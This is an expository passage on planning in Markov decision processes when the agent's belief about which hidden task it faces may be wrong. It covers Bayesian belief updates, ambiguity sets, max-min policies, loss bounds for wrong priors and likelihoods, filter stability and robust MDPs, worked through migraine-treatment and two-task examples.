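# Markov decision processes that are robust to errors in the agent's belief about which task it faces

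## Acting without knowing which environment one is in

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. In the basic model, the agent knows how its environment behaves, but often an agent faces one of several possible environments and has to start acting before it can tell which. It then relies on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible environments, and revises it as it makes observations. This belief can be wrong, and a policy that is optimal for a wrong belief can do badly. Planning that is robust to belief error means looking for a policy that still performs well when the correct probabilities differ somewhat from the agent's.

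### The model with a known environment

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ that the next state is $s'$ and the reward is $r$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The name refers to the Markov property: given the present state and action, earlier events carry no further information about what comes next. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions. The return of one run is the discounted sum of its rewards,

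$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and usually makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a sense of scale: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The value of a policy at a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows the policy, and an optimal policy has the highest value. When the states and actions are few and the probabilities known, dynamic programming finds such a policy by working backwards from later decisions to earlier ones.

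### A hidden task and a belief about it

A task here is one fully specified MDP. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) defines a latent MDP as a finite set of tasks that share their states and actions. At the start of each episode, one task $m$ is drawn at random with probability $\mu(m)$. The task stays the same until the episode ends, and the agent is not told which one it is. This model has also been called a hidden-model MDP and a contextual MDP, among other names. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024) gives undiagnosed illness and the unknown preferences of a website's users as everyday examples.

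Suppose a doctor is treating a patient with recurrent migraine, and 40% of such patients are "responders". Drug A stops an attack with probability 0.8 in responders and 0.3 in the others. Drug B stops an attack with probability 0.5 in both types. The patient's type is the task, and the course of treatment is the episode. Every attack begins in the same state, and the reward is 1 if the drug works and 0 otherwise.

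The doctor's belief starts at $b_0(m) = \mu(m)$, here 0.4 for "responder" and 0.6 for "non-responder". After each step Bayes' rule multiplies the old belief in each task by the probability which that task gave to the observed result, and then rescales so that the beliefs add up to 1:

$$b_{t+1}(m) = \frac{b_t(m)\, p_m(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)}{\sum_{m'} b_t(m')\, p_{m'}(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)}$$

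Suppose the doctor gives drug A and it works. The product for "responder" is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and for "non-responder" 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. They sum to 0.5, so the new belief in "responder" is 0.32 / 0.5 = 0.64. If the drug had failed, the products would have been 0.08 and 0.42, and the belief would have fallen to 0.16. Giving drug B would not change the belief, since its success rate is the same for both types.

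### Why the belief and the state are enough

When the task is hidden, the state alone no longer has the Markov property. The patient's attacks all look the same, but the outcomes of earlier ones help predict whether drug A will work now. So in principle the agent has to base each action on its entire history of states, actions and rewards.

The belief condenses that history without loss. Once the task and the present state are given, the past has no bearing on the future, so the probability of the next result depends on the history only through $b_t$ and $s_t$:

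$$\Pr(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid \text{history}, a_t) = \sum_m b_t(m)\, p_m(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The next belief also follows from the present one and the new observation. The probabilities of the agent's own past choices cancel in Bayes' rule, because the agent made them without seeing the task and they were therefore equally probable under every task. The pair $(b, s)$ is therefore enough to predict the next pair and the reward, as an MDP requires of a state. Such a summary is called a sufficient statistic. An agent that uses it can do as well as one that remembers everything, as *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) explains for the general case.

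That general case is the partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent receives only indirect signals of the state and the hidden part may change at every step. The latent MDP is a POMDP whose hidden part never changes during an episode. Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty*, use the same observation to turn planning with unknown parameters into a Bayes-adaptive MDP, an ordinary MDP in which the belief is part of the state. (One can also add the history in place of the belief, as *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) does.) Its optimal value satisfies

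$$V(b, s) = \max_a \sum_m b(m) \sum_{s', r} p_m(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\, r + \gamma V(b', s') \,\bigr]$$

where $b'$ is the belief after the agent has seen $r$ and $s'$. Because $b'$ appears on the right-hand side, the equation credits an action for what it teaches as well as for what it earns.

Planning with beliefs takes a lot of computation. Beliefs form a continuum even when there are few tasks, so planners have to approximate, as *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) points out for POMDPs in general. Exact planning in a latent MDP is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Kwon and colleagues note that a standard approximation, point-based value iteration, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of tasks.

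All of this assumes that the weights $\mu(m)$ and the probabilities $p_m$ are correct. Suppose the doctor thinks that drug A works for non-responders with probability 0.2, when the true figure is 0.3. Before any treatment, the doctor's belief in "responder" is 0.4, which is correct. After one success and one failure, the doctor computes 0.4 again because the two results cancel, but the correct belief is now 0.34. A policy that depends only on the computed belief cannot distinguish these two situations.

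### What an adaptive policy gains

An adaptive policy chooses actions based on the belief, while a memoryless policy uses only the present state. Under a memoryless policy, the doctor either gives the same drug at every attack or chooses between the two at random with fixed probabilities. At the start both drugs have the same overall chance of success, since 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, so the expected number of successes over two attacks is 1.00 for every memoryless policy.

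An adaptive doctor begins with drug A. If it works, the belief rises to 0.64, the chance that A works again is 0.62, and the doctor stays with it. If it fails, A's chance drops to 0.38 and the doctor switches to B, which has a 0.5 chance of working. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.06. The extra 0.06 is the value of the information from the first attack, which is a reason to try A first even if A were slightly worse on average. The gain is larger over a long course of treatment. A doctor who knew the type from the start would average 0.62 successes per attack, and a good adaptive policy approaches that figure as evidence accumulates.

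The loss from using a memoryless policy depends on the problem. Kwon and colleagues state that, with $M$ tasks, the best memoryless policy earns at least $1/M$ of what the best history-dependent policy earns. This guarantee is weak when $M$ is large. Some researchers still favor memoryless policies because they are simple to carry out. For example, *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) seeks the history-independent policy with the best average return over the candidate models.

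### Tasks that come in groups

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables*, model the similarity between tasks with a hierarchical latent MDP, which draws the task in two stages. It draws a task group $z$ with probability $w(z)$, then a task $m$ within that group with probability $\mu_z(m)$. In their version of the lunar-lander control problem, the group is the engine mode, normal or flipped (in flipped mode, the command for the left engine fires the right one). Within each group the engine power takes one of two values, which makes four tasks in all. The two modes require different ways of steering, while the power changes only the strength of the steering, so it makes sense for the agent to keep its belief over the two modes.

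A belief over groups implies a belief over tasks:

$$b(m) = \sum_z \mu_z(m)\, b(z)$$

The migraine example can use the numbers from Xu and colleagues' toy problem. Suppose 80% of patients who carry some gene are responders, and no other patients are. A doctor who thinks the patient is equally likely to be a carrier or not gives "responder" a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.4, the prior used above. The hierarchy contains more information than the flat list of tasks, since many different groupings would give the same 0.4.

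The formula is exact before any evidence comes in but usually not afterwards, because evidence changes the weights within a group as well as the belief over groups. When drug A works once, the probability that the patient is a carrier rises from 0.5 to 0.70. With the old weight of 0.8, the formula gives 0.56 for "responder", but the full Bayesian answer is 0.64, because the share of responders among carriers has also risen, to about 0.91. Xu and colleagues keep the weights fixed and treat the state and the group belief together as a sufficient statistic. This is strictly correct only when each observation has the same probability under every task in a group. In the lunar lander it is an approximation, reasonable to the extent that engine power matters less than engine mode.

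### Risk and ambiguity

A doctor who is sure that 40% of patients are responders faces risk, which means that the outcome is uncertain but its probabilities are known. If they suspect that the 40% came from an unrepresentative study, they face ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the distinction to the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight, who both wrote about it in 1921. A belief of 0.64 in "responder" is in error if correct weights and likelihoods would have led to another number. The patient turning out to be a non-responder does not by itself make the belief wrong.

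The best-known illustration is a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether the winning color is red or black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain both preferences. They imply that red and black each have a probability below one half in that urn, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

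A range of probabilities can explain these choices. Someone who thinks the share of red in the unknown urn could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and who judges each bet by its worst case, values a bet on either colour at 0.4 in the unknown urn and 0.5 in the known urn. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes a moderate pessimism, in which people do not expect the worst but act as if it were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies. The experiment is evidence about what people prefer, and a minority prefer the unknown urn both times. Whether an artificial agent should be averse to ambiguity depends on how harmful its errors would be.

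### A set of beliefs in place of one

An ambiguity set is the set of distributions that the agent treats as possibly correct. In a common construction, which Kuhn and colleagues survey, the set contains every distribution within some distance of a reference distribution. For an agent with a hidden task, the reference is the nominal belief $b$, which is the belief the agent has computed. After one success with drug A, the doctor's nominal probability of "responder" is 0.64, and the ambiguity set might contain every belief in which that probability is between 0.44 and 0.84.

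Total variation distance is one way to measure how far a distribution $\hat b$ lies from $b$. It is half the sum of the absolute differences,

$$d_{TV}(b, \hat b) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_m |b(m) - \hat b(m)|,$$

and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Between (0.64, 0.36) and (0.44, 0.56) it is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. An event may combine several outcomes, which matters as soon as there are more than two. Take four equally likely tasks and move to (0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15). No single probability has changed by more than 0.1, but the first two tasks together have gone from 0.5 to 0.7, so the distance is 0.2. The definition that Xu and colleagues print, read literally, compares single outcomes only. It agrees with total variation for two groups and allows larger departures when there are more.

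The radius $\xi$ is the greatest distance from the nominal belief that the set allows. At $\xi = 0$ the set contains only the nominal belief, and the agent does ordinary Bayesian planning. At $\xi = 1$ the set contains every possible belief, including certainty about any single task, so the nominal belief has no effect and the agent prepares for whichever task is worst for its policy. The doctor's range from 0.44 to 0.84 corresponds to $\xi = 0.2$.

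A max-min policy maximizes the lowest expected return over the beliefs in the set, as if an adversary saw the policy and then picked the worst belief within the radius $\xi$. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial-belief POMDP this way, replacing the single initial belief with a set. Suppose the doctor has one more attack to treat. Drug B succeeds with probability 0.5 whatever the belief, while drug A succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.5$q$, where $q$ is the probability of "responder". The adversary makes $q$ as low as the radius permits. With $\xi = 0.2$, $q$ falls to 0.44 and A still succeeds with probability 0.52, so the doctor keeps to A. With $\xi = 0.3$, $q$ falls to 0.34 and A succeeds with probability 0.47, so the max-min choice is B. The choice changes at $\xi = 0.24$. Switching to B lowers the chance of success by 0.12 if the nominal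 belief was right, and raises it by only 0.03 if the correct value of $q$ was 0.34.

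## Estimating what a wrong belief costs

A wrong belief lowers an agent's payoff only if it changes what the agent does. In the migraine example, a doctor with one attack left to treat should give drug A whenever the probability of "responder" is above 0.4. A doctor who puts this probability at 0.64 when 0.5 is correct still picks the better drug. The loss therefore depends on the size of the error, where it falls relative to the threshold where the best action changes, how much the actions differ in payoff, and whether the agent still has to decide how much evidence to gather.

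### One error, two different costs

Suppose an agent faces task A or task B, each with probability 0.5. A risky action gives a reward of 10 in A and −10 in B, and a safe action gives 3 in both. If $b$ is the probability of A, the risky action's expected reward is $10b - 10(1-b) = 20b - 10$, which exceeds 3 when $b$ is above 0.65. Before choosing, the agent receives signals that each indicate one of the tasks. Each signal is correct 60% of the time, but the agent thinks it is correct 90% of the time.

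After one signal for A, the agent believes 0.9 and expects the gamble to pay 8 on average. The correct belief is 0.6, at which the gamble is worth 2, so the agent gives up a sure 3 for it and loses 1. After two signals for A, the agent believes 0.988 where 0.692 is correct. The gamble is now worth 3.85, and the agent is right to take it. Since a signal for A and a signal for B cancel out, only the surplus of one over the other matters:

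| Surplus of signals for A | Agent's belief in A | Correct belief in A | Error | True worth of the gamble | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.300 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.692 | 0.296 | 3.85 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.771 | 0.227 | 5.43 | 0 |

An error of about 0.3 appears three times in the table but lowers the expected reward only once. An error of that size could also cause a far larger loss. If an agent believes slightly more than 0.65 when 0.35 is correct, it takes a gamble worth −3 instead of a sure 3, and loses 6. To protect itself after one signal, the agent could plan against an ambiguity set around 0.9, but the set would need a radius of 0.3 to include the correct belief, and the agent has no direct way of knowing that.

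### The effect on gathering information

Suppose the agent has seen two signals for A and can have one more before a single final choice. If the third signal is for B, the correct belief in A drops to 0.6 and the safe action becomes better by 1. This happens with probability 0.46, so the signal is worth about 0.46 to an agent that knows the signal's accuracy. The mistaken agent calculates that a signal for B would only lower its belief to 0.9, where it would still gamble, so it considers the signal worthless and would not give up any reward to get it. Learning the task for certain would be worth 4.0 at this point, but the mistaken agent estimates 0.16.

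Before the first signal, the same agent makes the opposite mistake. It expects an average payoff of 5.5 with one signal and 3 without, so it would give up as much as 2.5 for the signal. An agent that knows the true accuracy gains nothing from one signal, because its belief moves only to 0.6 or 0.4 and the safe action is best at both. The signal makes the mistaken agent worse off even if it is free. Half the time the signal indicates A and the agent takes a gamble with an expected payoff of 2, so its average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5.

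An agent that overrates its signals can thus give up too much reward for early evidence and then stop too soon. An agent that underrates them can also lose reward. If it thought its signals were right 55% of the time, two signals for A would raise its belief in A to only 0.60, and it would take the safe reward of 3 when the gamble is worth 3.85.

This sequential loss is easy to miss if one looks only at the final choice. In the Bayes-adaptive equation of the previous section, wrong likelihoods produce both wrong probabilities for the possible observations and a wrong next belief $b'$ after each one.

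### Where the errors come from

Belief errors enter at different points of Bayes' rule, which for two tasks takes a simple form in logarithms:

$$\log \frac{b_t(A)}{b_t(B)} = \log \frac{\mu(A)}{\mu(B)} + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{p_A(o_i)}{p_B(o_i)}$$

Here $o_i$ is the $i$-th observation. A wrong prior adds a constant error however many observations follow, while wrong likelihoods add a new error with every observation. In the example, a signal for A should add log 1.5, or 0.41, but the agent adds log 9, or 2.20, so it gives each signal more than five times the correct weight.

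Too little data can cause errors in both the prior and the likelihoods. If a clinic estimates from 100 past cases that 40% of patients are responders, the standard error is about 0.05. The errors in the likelihoods may be larger, since the clinic has to estimate them separately for each type of patient and each drug.

Tampering makes the observations themselves false. Suppose a sensor is 90% accurate, but an attacker flips 37.5% of its readings at random. The agent then receives correct readings 60% of the time and, if it is unaware of the attack, makes exactly the errors in the table. An attacker who chooses which readings to flip can do more harm, for instance by changing every reading in task B to A.

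Errors in a learned inference network can be harder to locate because the network contains no separate prior or likelihood to check. It takes in the history and produces a summary for the policy to use.

### Beliefs inside trained networks

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks drawn from a distribution, usually with a recurrent network whose memory carries information from step to step. Training for return pushes the agent towards Bayes-optimal behavior, so its memory might be expected to hold the Bayes-optimal belief. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, using problems small enough to compute the exact belief. Mikulik and colleagues had earlier found near-optimal behavior without an equivalent belief, but only in stationary bandits, where an agent chooses repeatedly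 among options with unknown payoffs.

Kuo and colleagues trained one network to translate the agent's internal states into exact beliefs and another to do the reverse. They measured each translation's error and how much return the agent lost by acting on translated states. The usual test only decodes beliefs from internal states. This can mislead, because even an untrained recurrent layer keeps enough of the history for a powerful decoder to recover the belief.

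The experiments compared a standard agent, which learns only from reward, with a predictive agent, whose memory learns by predicting the next observation and reward. On most of the problems both agents earned close to the optimal return, but the predictive agent's internal states were closer to the exact belief. On the hardest problems the standard agent also earned less than the predictive agent. One of these problems, the "oracle bandit", has ten ordinary options, one of which pays 5 while the rest pay 1. An eleventh option gives a small payout that encodes which one pays 5. The standard agent learned to try the eleventh option first but did not consistently use the information in its payout.

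Another test changed the likelihoods after training. In the Tiger problem, an agent can open one of two doors or listen for a noisy clue about where the tiger is. Finding the treasure earns a reward of 10, finding the tiger brings a penalty of 100, and listening brings a penalty of 1. Kuo and colleagues trained agents on a version in which the tiger moves and clues are right 70% of the time, then tested them with clues that were right 80% of the time. The predictive agent averaged −15.9, near the optimum, while the standard agent averaged −25.6.

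So a high return on the training tasks is weak evidence that an agent holds the right belief, and a wrong belief can become apparent when conditions change. These were toy problems, chosen because the exact answer is computable, so it remains unclear how often larger agents have the same fault. Robust planning is also difficult to apply to a standard recurrent agent, because it needs a nominal belief at the centre of the ambiguity set and the agent supplies only a vector of activations.

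### Uncertain beliefs and miscalibrated beliefs

A belief is uncertain if it spreads its probability over several tasks, and miscalibrated if its probabilities do not match how often each task occurs when the agent holds that belief. After one signal, the belief of 0.6 that the task is A is uncertain and calibrated. The agent's belief of 0.9 is more confident but miscalibrated, because the task is A in only 60% of the episodes in which the agent holds it.

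Uncertainty and miscalibration cause separate losses. An agent that knew the task would gamble in A and play safe in B, averaging 6.5. An agent that sees one signal and uses the right accuracy for it can average at most 3. This loss of 3.5 is due to uncertainty, and only better evidence can recover it. The mistaken agent averages 2.5, losing another 0.5 to miscalibration. Planning against a set of beliefs can recover at most that 0.5.

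An even belief does not show that the agent needs a large ambiguity set, since a belief of 0.5 may be exactly right and a belief of 0.99 may be badly wrong. A calibrated belief can also be in error. If the task is A half the time, an agent that ignores its signals and stays at 0.5 is calibrated, even though the evidence supports 0.6 after a signal for A. A calibration test would therefore catch an overconfident agent but miss this one.

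### How much a wrong prior can cost

When only the prior is wrong, a short argument limits the loss. Let $b$ be the agent's prior over tasks and $b^*$ the correct one. Let $\pi$ be the best policy for $b$ and $\pi^*$ the best policy for $b^*$, and let $f(m)$ be the amount by which $\pi^*$ earns more than $\pi$ in task $m$. The average of $f$ under $b$ cannot be positive, because $\pi$ is the best policy for $b$. The average of $f$ under $b^*$ is the loss. Moving from one distribution to another changes an average by at most the total variation distance times the range of the quantity averaged, so

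$$\text{loss} \le d_{TV}(b, b^*)\,\bigl[\max_m f(m) - \min_m f(m)\bigr].$$

The bound also covers the agent's choice after one signal if no more signals follow, because the agent then doesn't use its wrong likelihoods again. The safe action earns 7 less than the gamble in A and 13 more in B, a range of 20. With an error of 0.3, the loss is therefore at most 6, which is the worst case found above. The actual loss is 1.

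Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, prove results of this kind for a much wider class of problems, in which the hidden state may change and may take a continuum of values. They use costs instead of rewards. If the cost of a step lies between 0 and $C$, and the two priors are a distance $d$ apart, the optimal costs for the two priors differ by at most $2dC/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that plans with the wrong prior incurs at most $4dC/(1-\gamma)$ more than the optimal cost. (They define total variation as twice the distance used here, so these formulas have an extra factor of 2.) With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $C = 1$, the total cost of an episode can reach 100, and an error of 0.01 in the prior adds at most 4. The optimal cost is therefore continuous in total variation, which means that the effect of an error in the prior shrinks to zero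 as the error does.

Other ways of measuring closeness do not guarantee this. The difference arises when the tasks form a continuum, such as all the possible weights of a robot's load, but not when there is a finite list of tasks. Priors converge weakly if the average of every bounded continuous function under them converges to its average under the limiting prior. As $n$ grows, a prior that puts all its probability on $1/n$ converges weakly to one that puts it all on 0, although the total variation distance between the two is 1 for every $n$.

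Kara and Yüksel give counterexamples in which weak convergence is not enough. In one of them, a hidden number is ½ or 1 with equal probability, and the agent must guess it with the smallest average squared error. A sensor reports only whether the number is at least ½, so the reading is always "yes". The best guess is ¾, with an average squared error of 1/16. Suppose the agent's prior has ½ − 1/$n$ in place of ½. However large $n$ is, this agent takes "yes" to mean that the number is 1 and guesses 1, so its average squared error is 1/8, twice the minimum.

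The problem comes from the sensor's jump at ½. If the distribution of readings changes smoothly with the hidden value, as it does when the sensor adds Gaussian noise, weak convergence is enough, given further conditions on continuity and the set of actions. When a prior is estimated from data, the observed frequencies converge weakly to the true distribution but generally not in total variation, so a designer who uses them directly should check that the distribution of readings changes smoothly in this way. If the true prior has a density, some estimators converge to it in total variation.

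These theorems assume that the agent knows the observation likelihoods. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2024) surveys later work that also allows a wrong transition model. In that work, the loss vanishes if the assumed transition model converges to the true one in total variation along every converging sequence of actions. Convergence for each fixed action is not enough in general, but it implies this stronger condition when the agent has finitely many actions.

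### The length of the episode

Exact Bayesian planning is often too expensive, so many agents use Thompson sampling: at each step the agent draws one task at random from its current belief and takes the action that is best for that task. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare Thompson sampling under a wrong prior with Thompson sampling under the right one. Over $H$ steps of a bandit problem, if the best and worst actions differ in mean reward by at most $\Delta$ and the priors are $\varepsilon$ apart in total variation, the expected total rewards differ by at most

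$$2H^2 \varepsilon \Delta.$$

At each step, the two posteriors are on average at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so the two versions of the algorithm can choose the same action except with probability $2\varepsilon$. Over $H$ steps, the probability that they diverge is at most $2H\varepsilon$. Once they diverge, their rewards over the episode differ by at most $H\Delta$. Multiplying the two gives the bound, $2H^2\varepsilon\Delta$, with one factor of $H$ from each.

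With $\Delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 2 for a ten-step episode and 50 for a fifty-step episode, where 50 is the most the agent could lose. If the agent plans optimally for its wrong prior, the range of $f$ in the argument above is at most $2H\Delta$, so the loss is at most $2H\varepsilon\Delta$, or 1 over fifty steps. This argument does not apply to Thompson sampling, which is not the optimal policy for its prior. Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which the loss is about $H^2\varepsilon/2$, so a better proof could not remove the quadratic growth in general. Their construction needs a long episode, far more actions than steps and a very small $\varepsilon$, so the loss may be much smaller in ordinary problems.

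The result also helps estimate how much data a prior needs. In the cases that Simchowitz and colleagues analyze, the number of past episodes needed to estimate the prior to within $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. To keep the bound on the loss constant as the episode length $H$ grows, $\varepsilon$ has to shrink as $1/H^2$, so the amount of data needed grows as $H^4$. In their simulation with six actions and ten steps, an agent that learned both the means and the correlations of the rewards from 5,000 exploratory episodes performed nearly as well as one with the correct prior, while the performance of an agent that learned only the means levelled off well below that.

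### Separating task inference from model error

In practice an agent may have a wrong belief and a wrong model at once. Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two for agents that learn from recorded data on many tasks. Their agent compresses each observation into an internal state and summarizes its recent experience in a vector $z$, which stands in for the identity of the task. A learned model then predicts the next internal state and the reward. For any fixed policy, the value computed in this model differs from the true value by at most

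$$\frac{\epsilon^R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon^P,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute size, $\epsilon^R$ is the error in predicted rewards and $\epsilon^P$ the error in predicted transitions. Each error is a sum of three parts. The abstraction error arises because the internal state leaves out something relevant. The model error is what remains wrong when the model receives the true identity of the task. The task-inference error is the change in the model's predictions when it receives $z$ in place of the true identity.

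Nakhaei and colleagues estimated the three parts of $\epsilon^P$ by training extra networks that had access to the true task. The task-inference error was the largest part in most of their experiments, which suggests that better inference would help such agents more than a better model would. The estimates come from three training runs per experiment.

The bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, a transition error of 0.01 allows a value error of 99, although no return can exceed 100. The square of $1-\gamma$ appears because a wrong transition model can cause a mistake at every step, and each mistake can affect all later rewards. A wrong prior is a mistake about a single draw at the start of the episode, so its bound contains only the first power of $1-\gamma$.

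Task-inference error also differs from belief error. After one signal, the two-task agent with the correct belief of 0.6 in A predicts that the next signal will indicate A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. An observer who knows that the task is A predicts 0.6. By the measure of Nakhaei and colleagues, the agent has a task-inference error, even though its belief is correct for the evidence it has. A large value may therefore mean that the agent reasons badly or that it has seen too little evidence, and only bad reasoning counts as belief error.

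### When later evidence corrects the belief

With correct likelihoods, a wrong prior usually matters less as evidence accumulates. Suppose an agent knows that its signals are 60% accurate but starts with a probability of 0.9 on task A when 0.5 is correct. Its odds on A are then nine times too high at every step. If the task is B and signals for B outnumber those for A by 10, the agent assigns A a probability of 0.135, when the correct value is 0.017. With a lead of 20, both probabilities are below 0.003. Reaching that lead takes about 100 signals, because the lead grows by one for every five signals on average.

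Control theorists call the rule that updates the belief a filter, and they study whether it corrects a wrong prior under the name "filter stability". In the survey by Kara and Yüksel, a filter is stable if the beliefs computed from a wrong prior and from the right prior merge as observations accumulate. The wrong prior must give some probability to everything that is possible under the right one, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero.

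One stability theorem relies on the hidden state changing at random, which gradually reduces the influence of the starting point. It guarantees no convergence in a latent MDP, because the task stays fixed for the whole episode and the theorem's convergence factor is then at least 1. Stability has to come from the observations instead. *Stochastic Observability and Filter Stability Under Several Criteria* (McDonald and Yüksel, 2024) proves that a condition called observability ensures that the belief eventually corrects itself. For finitely many tasks and observations, the one-step version in the survey requires the tasks' observation distributions to be linearly independent. The two signal distributions in the example, (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), meet this requirement.

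The condition is stricter than necessary when the task is fixed. Three tasks that produce a signal for A with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 fail it, because the middle distribution is the average of the other two, but a long run of signals is still enough to tell them apart. The agent's actions must still produce observations that are informative about the task. A doctor who starts with a belief of 0.1 in "responder" and never plans more than two attacks ahead always prefers drug B. Because drug B has the same success rate in responders and non-responders, its results leave the belief at 0.1, and the doctor never tries drug A. *Robustness to Incorrect Priors and Controlled Filter Stability in Partially Observed Stochastic Control* (McDonald and Yüksel, 2021) studies this link between filter stability and the performance of policies designed for a wrong prior.

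Long-run correction also helps little when episodes are short. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a new visitor leaves. In a latent MDP, the agent starts every episode with the same wrong prior unless it revises that prior between episodes.

With wrong likelihoods, by contrast, more evidence can make the belief worse. Suppose the agent thinks that signals name A 90% of the time in task A and 50% of the time in task B, when the true figures are 60% and 40%. If the task is A, about 60% of the signals name A, which is closer to the 50% the agent expects in B than to the 90% it expects in A. After 20 signals, 12 of them for A, the agent's belief in A is 0.003, when it should be 0.835. Further signals make the agent more certain of the wrong task. The agent in the main example is overconfident along the way but ends up with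 the right answer, because 60% is closer to the 90% it expects in A than to the 10% it expects in B.

"Closer" here refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of an observation and the probability that the model gives it. Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, extend this idea to an agent whose actions affect what it sees. They allow all the models the agent considers to be wrong, and study the steady states in which its behavior can settle. In a steady state, the agent's belief rests on the models whose divergence from the truth is smallest when weighted by how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. The policy therefore shapes the belief that supports it. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, described the same circular relationship for static problems.

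*Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) explains that if the agent's set of models includes the true one, steady-state beliefs concentrate on it. Esponda and Pouzo point out that even then, a false belief can survive if the agent never tries the actions that would expose it.

One example is a worker who looks for jobs without realizing that layoffs are more common when new jobs are scarce. Most of the worker's searches happen in bad times, so the worker concludes that jobs are harder to find than they are on average, and accepts wages that are too low. More searching does not help, because the new experience also comes mostly from bad times and fits the mistaken model equally well.

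## Deciding what may be wrong: the belief, the dynamics or the observations

When more evidence does not remove an error, an agent can still guard against it with a max-min policy. The designer then has to decide what the imagined adversary may change: the task, the probabilities of what happens next, the state the agent sees, or the agent's belief over tasks. Researchers call all the resulting policies "robust", but they can differ a great deal in what they do. (Reweighting groups in a training set, as in supervised learning, is a different problem again.)

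The two-task example from the previous section is small enough that we can try each adversary in turn. After one signal for task A, the agent assigns probability 0.9 to A and expects a reward of 8 from the gamble, compared with a guaranteed 3 from the alternative.

### The worst task in a list

The simplest adversary picks the task and ignores the agent's belief. If $V_m(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in task $m$, the objective is

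$$\max_\pi \min_m V_m(\pi).$$

If the agent gambles in the example, the adversary picks B. The safe action earns 3 in both tasks, and no policy can earn more than 3 in B, so the max-min policy is to play safe regardless of the signals. Even at a belief of 0.999, the agent turns down a gamble from which it expects to earn almost 10.

Evidence about the task can help even an agent that prepares for the worst task. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes an agent that keeps returning to a junction. One of its two actions leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with a reward of 0, and which action is right depends on the task. An agent without memory can do no better than choose at random at every visit. An agent with memory chooses at random once, sees where it ends up, and picks the right action from then on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, memory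 raises the worst-case return from 2.37 to 4.29, compared with 4.74 for an agent that knows the task. Learning helps here because the two tasks are equally hard. In the earlier two-task example, B is the worse task, so an agent that prepares for the worst prepares for B whatever the evidence.

### The transition probabilities

In a robust MDP the agent sees the true state, but does not know exactly how the environment will respond. Garud Iyengar published an influential version of this model in 2005, as did Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. The adversary picks a transition model $P$ from a set $\mathcal{P}$:

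$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}^{\pi, P}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr].$$

In a common version, $\mathcal{P}$ contains every model that stays within a distance $\rho$ of a nominal model at each state and action. Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, give the equation that the optimal value then satisfies:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Bigl[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \Bigr].$$

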